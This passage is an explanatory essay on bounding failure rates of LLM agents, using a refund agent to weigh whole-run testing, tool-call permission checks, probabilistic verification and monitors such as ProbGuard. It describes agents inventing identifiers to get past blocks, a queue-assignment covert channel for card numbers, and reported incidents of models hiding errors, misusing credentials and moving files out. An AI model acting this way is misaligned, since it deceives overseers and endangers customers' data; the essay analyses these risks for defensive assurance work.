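The 20 percent figure holds only if 0.1 percent is the average over the histories the agent itself produces, where a history is everything that happened before the step. Step tests average over histories the tester chose. Suppose the payment system times out in 5 percent of real runs, and in half of those runs the agent then pays the refund twice. If the tester's histories contain no timeouts, every step test can pass, yet 2.5 percent of runs will include a double refund.

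A tester who doesn't know how often each history occurs therefore needs the 0.1 percent limit to hold for every history the agent can reach. If it does, 18.1 percent is an upper bound even when the steps depend on each other, because at least 99.9 percent of the runs that are clean before each step are still clean after it.

Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), cites a result showing that errors in systems that learn by imitation can grow with the square of the number of steps. In the worst case, the first mistake puts the agent in an unfamiliar situation and it gets every later step wrong. Over 200 steps, an initial error rate of 0.1 percent per step would then produce about 19 mistakes per run on average, compared with 0.2 if mistakes didn't lead to more mistakes. The chance of at least one mistake would be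 18.1 percent either way, so this effect matters for claims about total damage but not for claims about how often runs are free of mistakes.

### Treating a whole run as one test

The binomial bound works again if the tester treats a trajectory, the full sequence of observations and actions in one run, as a single test. The tester draws a task at random, resets the environment, and lets the agent finish. The judge fails the run if any step breaks a rule. Steps within a run can depend on each other in any way, provided the runs are independent. Then 2,995 clean runs support the same 0.1 percent bound as before, but the bound applies to the failure rate of whole runs.

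Testing single steps would take about as many steps as testing full runs. For the union bound to give 0.1 percent per run, the violation rate at each of the 200 steps has to be below 5 in a million, and showing that takes about 599,000 step tests with no violations. The 2,995 full runs also contain 599,000 steps, and each of those steps follows a history that the agent actually produced.

At 5 seconds a step, the runs take about 35 days of computing, which the shop can divide among many machines. Judging the runs may take longer, since a person who needs 20 minutes to read each one would need about 1,000 hours for all 2,995. A program can check some rules, such as whether each refund matches an order.

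The shop can't let an untested agent pay thousands of real refunds, so it has to run the tests in a simulation. Dantas and colleagues list the gap between sandboxed tests and open-ended use as a risk for all the research they reviewed. Suppose 2 percent of real runs involve something the simulation leaves out, such as a customer who threatens legal action. The agent could fail in all of those runs, so the 2,995 clean runs support a bound of only about 2.1 percent on real failures, and more simulated runs can't bring it below 2 percent.

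Some harm appears only after a run has ended. The agent might email a customer the wrong return address, and the parcel disappears a week later. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two incidents involving its agents as critical but didn't discover or disclose them until months later. If half of all failures are still invisible when the judge marks a run, 2,995 clean runs support a bound of 0.2 percent on the failure rate instead of 0.1 percent. The shop could wait longer before marking, but the assurance claim would have to include the waiting time.

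### Rules over a short list of tool calls

Developers can also make the output space small again. The agent still writes free text, but the shop's software acts only on text that forms a recognised tool call, such as issuing a refund, sending an email or closing a ticket. A permission check examines each call before the software carries it out. The limit of 50 euros per refund, used earlier to illustrate the case for safe use over safe models, is one such check. But it applies to each call separately, so an agent that makes 200 refunds can still pay out 10,000 euros.

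A rule about the whole run needs a memory. Suppose the check stores the total r already refunded on an order and allows a new refund a only if

r + a ≤ price paid.

The total refunded starts at zero, and no permitted refund can take it above the price. It therefore stays within the price after any number of steps, whatever the agent writes. Unlike step tests, this proof covers every history, and it requires no testing of the model. It assumes that every payment goes through the check, that the check handles one refund at a time, and that the recorded price is right.

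Dantas and colleagues consider runtime checks the most mature way to constrain agents, but say that the published guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. Existing verified systems handle between 5 and 30 actions. Someone must also write the rules correctly, because a proof about a wrong rule gives false assurance. When the older model GPT-4o translated task descriptions into a formal planning language on one benchmark, 96.1 percent of its translations had valid syntax, but only 24.8 percent had the right meaning. Newer models probably do better.

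Blocking a call also changes the agent's next input. In one study from the survey, a monitor blocked up to 94 percent of the unsafe actions attempted by two open models handling customer transactions. In most settings, the models still completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly, partly because they invented customer identifiers to get around the blocks. If a monitor independently misses each unsafe action with a probability of 6 percent, an agent that attempts 20 unsafe actions has a 71 percent chance of getting at least one through.

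Dantas and colleagues rate this evidence as very uncertain because nobody has replicated the study. Agent-C, a system that makes the model generate a permitted call in place of a forbidden one, had better results. It raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7 to 100 percent and its task success from 66.1 to 70.6 percent. In either case, testing the agent without the check doesn't show how the agent behaves with it, so the whole-run tests should include the check.

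### Rules that depend on uncertain facts

The refund rule uses facts from the shop's own records, but other rules depend on facts that software can only estimate, such as whether a file contains personal data. A simple monitor turns each estimate into a yes or no. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can be unsafe. In its example, an agent is about to send two messages to an outside service. A classifier gives the first a 45 percent chance of being confidential and the second 25 percent, so a monitor with a 50 percent cut-off treats both as not confidential. But the chance that at least one is confidential is 59 percent if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70 percent if they are not.

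Their method keeps the probabilities and works in three steps:

1. Give each uncertain fact a range of probabilities. For a tool that can fail, such as a program that redacts personal data, an upper limit comes from tests and the Clopper–Pearson formula.
2. Write rules, in a logic language called Datalog, for how each tool call passes facts along. A copy of a sensitive file is sensitive, and a file made by joining two others is sensitive if either of them is. A redacted file is still sensitive if the original was and the redaction failed.
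3. Before a risky call, calculate the highest violation probability that any pattern of dependence between the facts would allow. Block the call if this is above a chosen limit.

Suppose file A has a 90 percent chance of being sensitive, file B has a 20 percent chance, and redaction fails 10 percent of the time. The agent redacts A, joins the result to B, and sends a copy to another company.

| Event | Worst case | If the facts are independent |
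|---|---|---|
| Redacted A is still sensitive | 10 percent | 0.9 × 0.1 = 9 percent |
| The joined file is sensitive | 10 + 20 = 30 percent | 9 + 20 − 1.8 = 27.2 percent |
| The agent sends sensitive data | 30 percent | 27.2 percent |

In the worst case, redaction fails only when A is sensitive, and B is sensitive only when the redacted version of A isn't. A shop that blocked every call with a risk of 30 percent or more would block this one if it used the worst-case estimate, but allow it if it assumed independence. The difference between the two estimates can be much larger. Redacting a file twice would reduce the failure rate from 10 to 1 percent if the two attempts were independent, but a program that misses a name once will probably miss it again.

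The exact calculation has to consider up to 2^n combinations of n facts, which takes too long during a run. Solko-Breslin and colleagues replace it with one that tracks only single facts and pairs of facts. They prove that its answer is never below the true worst case, so it blocks everything the exact calculation would block, and possibly more.

They tested the method on records of 197 runs with shell commands and 377 runs with other tools. They assigned random probabilities to the facts and left out complicated runs so that they could calculate the exact worst case for comparison. With limits of 20, 50 and 80 percent, the method blocked every action whose exact worst case was too high, as the proof guarantees. The more informative result is that at least 98 percent of its blocks were correct at every limit. A sampling method that assumed independence caught only 60 to 70 percent of the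 risky actions in the shell runs. The new method took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average, compared with 1 to 7 seconds for Praline, an earlier program.

These experiments show that the approximation is accurate, but not that agents leaked less data. The probabilities were random, and an action counted as "risky" if its calculated risk was high.

The guarantee also assumes that attackers can't influence how often the tools fail. A customer could break this assumption by spelling out an account number in words to get it past a detector. Even without an attacker, the agent may use a tool on different files from those the tester chose for measuring its failure rate, so the problem of unfamiliar histories returns.

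Long runs can also weaken the guarantee. If an agent joins 100 files that each have a 1 percent chance of being sensitive, the worst-case chance that the combined file is sensitive is 100 percent. Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can become useless in this way. They also point out that real agents often write and run their own scripts, which nobody can model in advance. Once the permitted calls include "run this script", the output space is effectively open-ended again.

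### Learning how runs unfold

Only one of the 38 studies in Dantas and colleagues' survey bases its monitoring on a probabilistic model. That study, *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025), estimates the risk of a future violation from records of earlier runs. The true number of such studies is a little higher, because a repeat search found eligible papers that the survey had missed, including another probabilistic monitor.

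ProbGuard describes each moment of a run with a few yes-or-no facts, which together make up a state. For a refund, the facts might be whether the customer has asked for one, whether the agent has checked the customer's identity, and whether the agent has paid. ProbGuard counts how often each state follows each other state in the recorded runs and turns the counts into probabilities. It uses these to calculate the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state.

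Suppose a customer has asked for a refund and the agent hasn't checked their identity. In the records, the agent checks it next 90 percent of the time, keeps talking 8 percent of the time, and pays without checking 2 percent of the time. If nothing goes wrong once it has checked, the risk u from this state satisfies

u = 0.02 + 0.08u, which gives u = 2.2 percent.

The monitor acts when the chance of staying safe falls below a threshold. It can stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt. Wang and Wei tried both on a simulated household agent that used GPT-4o-mini:

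| Monitor | Unsafe | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6 percent | 59.4 percent |
| Stops the agent below a 50 percent chance of safety | 21.4 percent | 41.1 percent |
| Stops the agent below 90 percent | 2.6 percent | 10.4 percent |
| Warns the agent below 90 percent | 14.1 percent | 47.7 percent |

In a driving simulator where the driver was not a language model, the monitor warned of violations up to 15.8 seconds in advance with no false alarms when its threshold was 30 percent. When the threshold was 50 percent, the false-alarm rate was 75 percent.

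None of these results comes with a guarantee. Wang and Wei calculate that they would need 185 to 1,016 recorded runs for driving and 530 to 100,000 for household tasks to estimate the risk to within 10 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. They deliberately used 30 per scenario to see whether the monitor was useful with little data. An error of 10 points is also 100 times the failure rate in the shop's claim. If 185 whole runs all passed, the binomial formula would give an upper bound of 1.6 percent on the failure rate without any model of states. ProbGuard's advantage is that it estimates the risk during a run, while it is still possible to intervene.

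The method also assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state. Two customers may both have asked for a refund and passed the identity check, but one has spent ten messages persuading the agent to make an exception. If the yes-or-no facts don't record the persuasion, the model assigns both customers the same risk. Partition testing has the same problem when a cell isn't homogeneous. Wang and Wei acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover a poor choice of facts.

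### Are three layers structurally required?

A position paper by Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, proposes dividing an agent's safety into three separately certified layers. Their example is a robot that visits residents in a care home. The first layer checks the robot's plan against instructions and policy before it sets out. The second checks whether the robot may operate in its current surroundings, and blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The third controls the robot's movements, for instance by limiting the force of its arm. Each layer has a contract stating what the layer guarantees, and with what probability, if its assumptions hold. Each layer's guarantee provides the assumption for the next.

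With success probabilities of 95, 90 and 92 percent, which are illustrative, the chance that all three layers succeed is at least

0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 77 percent.

This is the union bound again. A tester who knows each layer's pass rate on the cases that passed the earlier layers can multiply those rates to get the exact overall pass rate, which in the example is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 85.7 percent.

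Another formula in the paper adds the chances that two layers fail together. Bensalem and colleagues present the result as a lower bound on safety, but it is an upper bound, because the formula counts as safe any run in which all three layers fail. In their example, the formula gives 83.0 percent, while the exact value at the same failure rates is 82.6 percent. A developer who relied on the formula would overstate the system's safety.

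The argument that three layers are "structurally required" starts from the fact that no check can use information that doesn't exist yet. The robot needs permission before it acts, can't observe a room before it gets there, and has no movements to check until it moves. This reasoning is sound, but there are three layers because Bensalem and colleagues chose three requirements. They also count a single program that runs all the checks in order as three layers with hidden boundaries, so their definition excludes the most obvious counterexample.

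The shop's agent has no arm to control, but every email and payment result gives it new information. It might need only two kinds of check, or a new check at every step. Tests of whole runs can also bound the combined rate of all three kinds of failure without any layers, though they can't prevent a failure. Bensalem and colleagues make a better case for explicit layers, arguing that they let outsiders audit and measure each layer separately.

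They concede that their bounds are targets, which developers can't yet use as certificates. One reason is that the steps of a run depend on each other, so standard statistics don't apply to them. They add that the same instruction can lead to different plans, but this variation alone doesn't rule out standard statistics, which can handle random outcomes such as coin tosses. A tester could record whether each layer succeeded in each of several thousand independent runs, then compute three binomial bounds. These would support a claim like the 77 percent one, as long as the simulation matched real use.

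### What a permitted call can contain

An agent with a short list of actions can still have a large output space. The shop's check can ensure that emails go only to the customer who opened the ticket, but the body of a 32-token email can still be any of about 10^160 texts. Restricting recipients doesn't prevent a forbidden refund promise. The shop could have a judge read each email before it is sent, but the judge's error rate would then limit the guarantee. Or it could make the agent choose from 20 approved templates and fill in an order number and an amount. A person could review all 20, but customers with unusual questions would get poor answers.

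Even choices from a short list can carry information over many steps. Suppose an agent can only assign tickets to ten queues. If each queue stands for a digit, the agent can pass on a 16-digit card number with 16 permitted assignments. Checking each call separately would reveal nothing wrong. It would be easier to keep card numbers away from the agent than to rule out every possible code.

### Published incidents

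In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents involving unreleased models in training and evaluation. According to Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*, the models hid errors, misused credentials and moved files online, and some communicated across environments. The four that Forlini reported in October involved financial, medical and government data. Checks on tool calls could have supported useful claims about some of this behaviour:

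| Reported behaviour | Claim that a check could support | What the claim leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Misusing credentials | The agent can use only the credentials issued for its task | Misuse of a credential that the task requires |
| Moving files online | No file marked as sensitive goes to an outside address | Unmarked files, and text copied into a permitted message |
| Communicating across environments | The environments share no network or storage | Connections that nobody knew about |
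| Hiding errors | The log contains every tool call and its result | Whether the agent's own account agrees with the log |

Exact rules suit the first three because they concern operations that software can block. Each claim would hold only if the check covered every way to perform the operation, and an agent that can run its own scripts may find one it doesn't cover. An agent can hide an error entirely in text, so a list of permitted calls wouldn't prevent it, though a complete log would help someone discover it.

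A failure rate can't be calculated from the ten incidents without knowing the number of runs and the share of failures that somebody noticed. The two critical incidents show that failures can go unnoticed for months. The September cases also show that testing agents is itself risky. An agent that moves files online during an evaluation has acted outside the simulation, so the shop would need its permission checks in place before the first of its 2,995 test runs.
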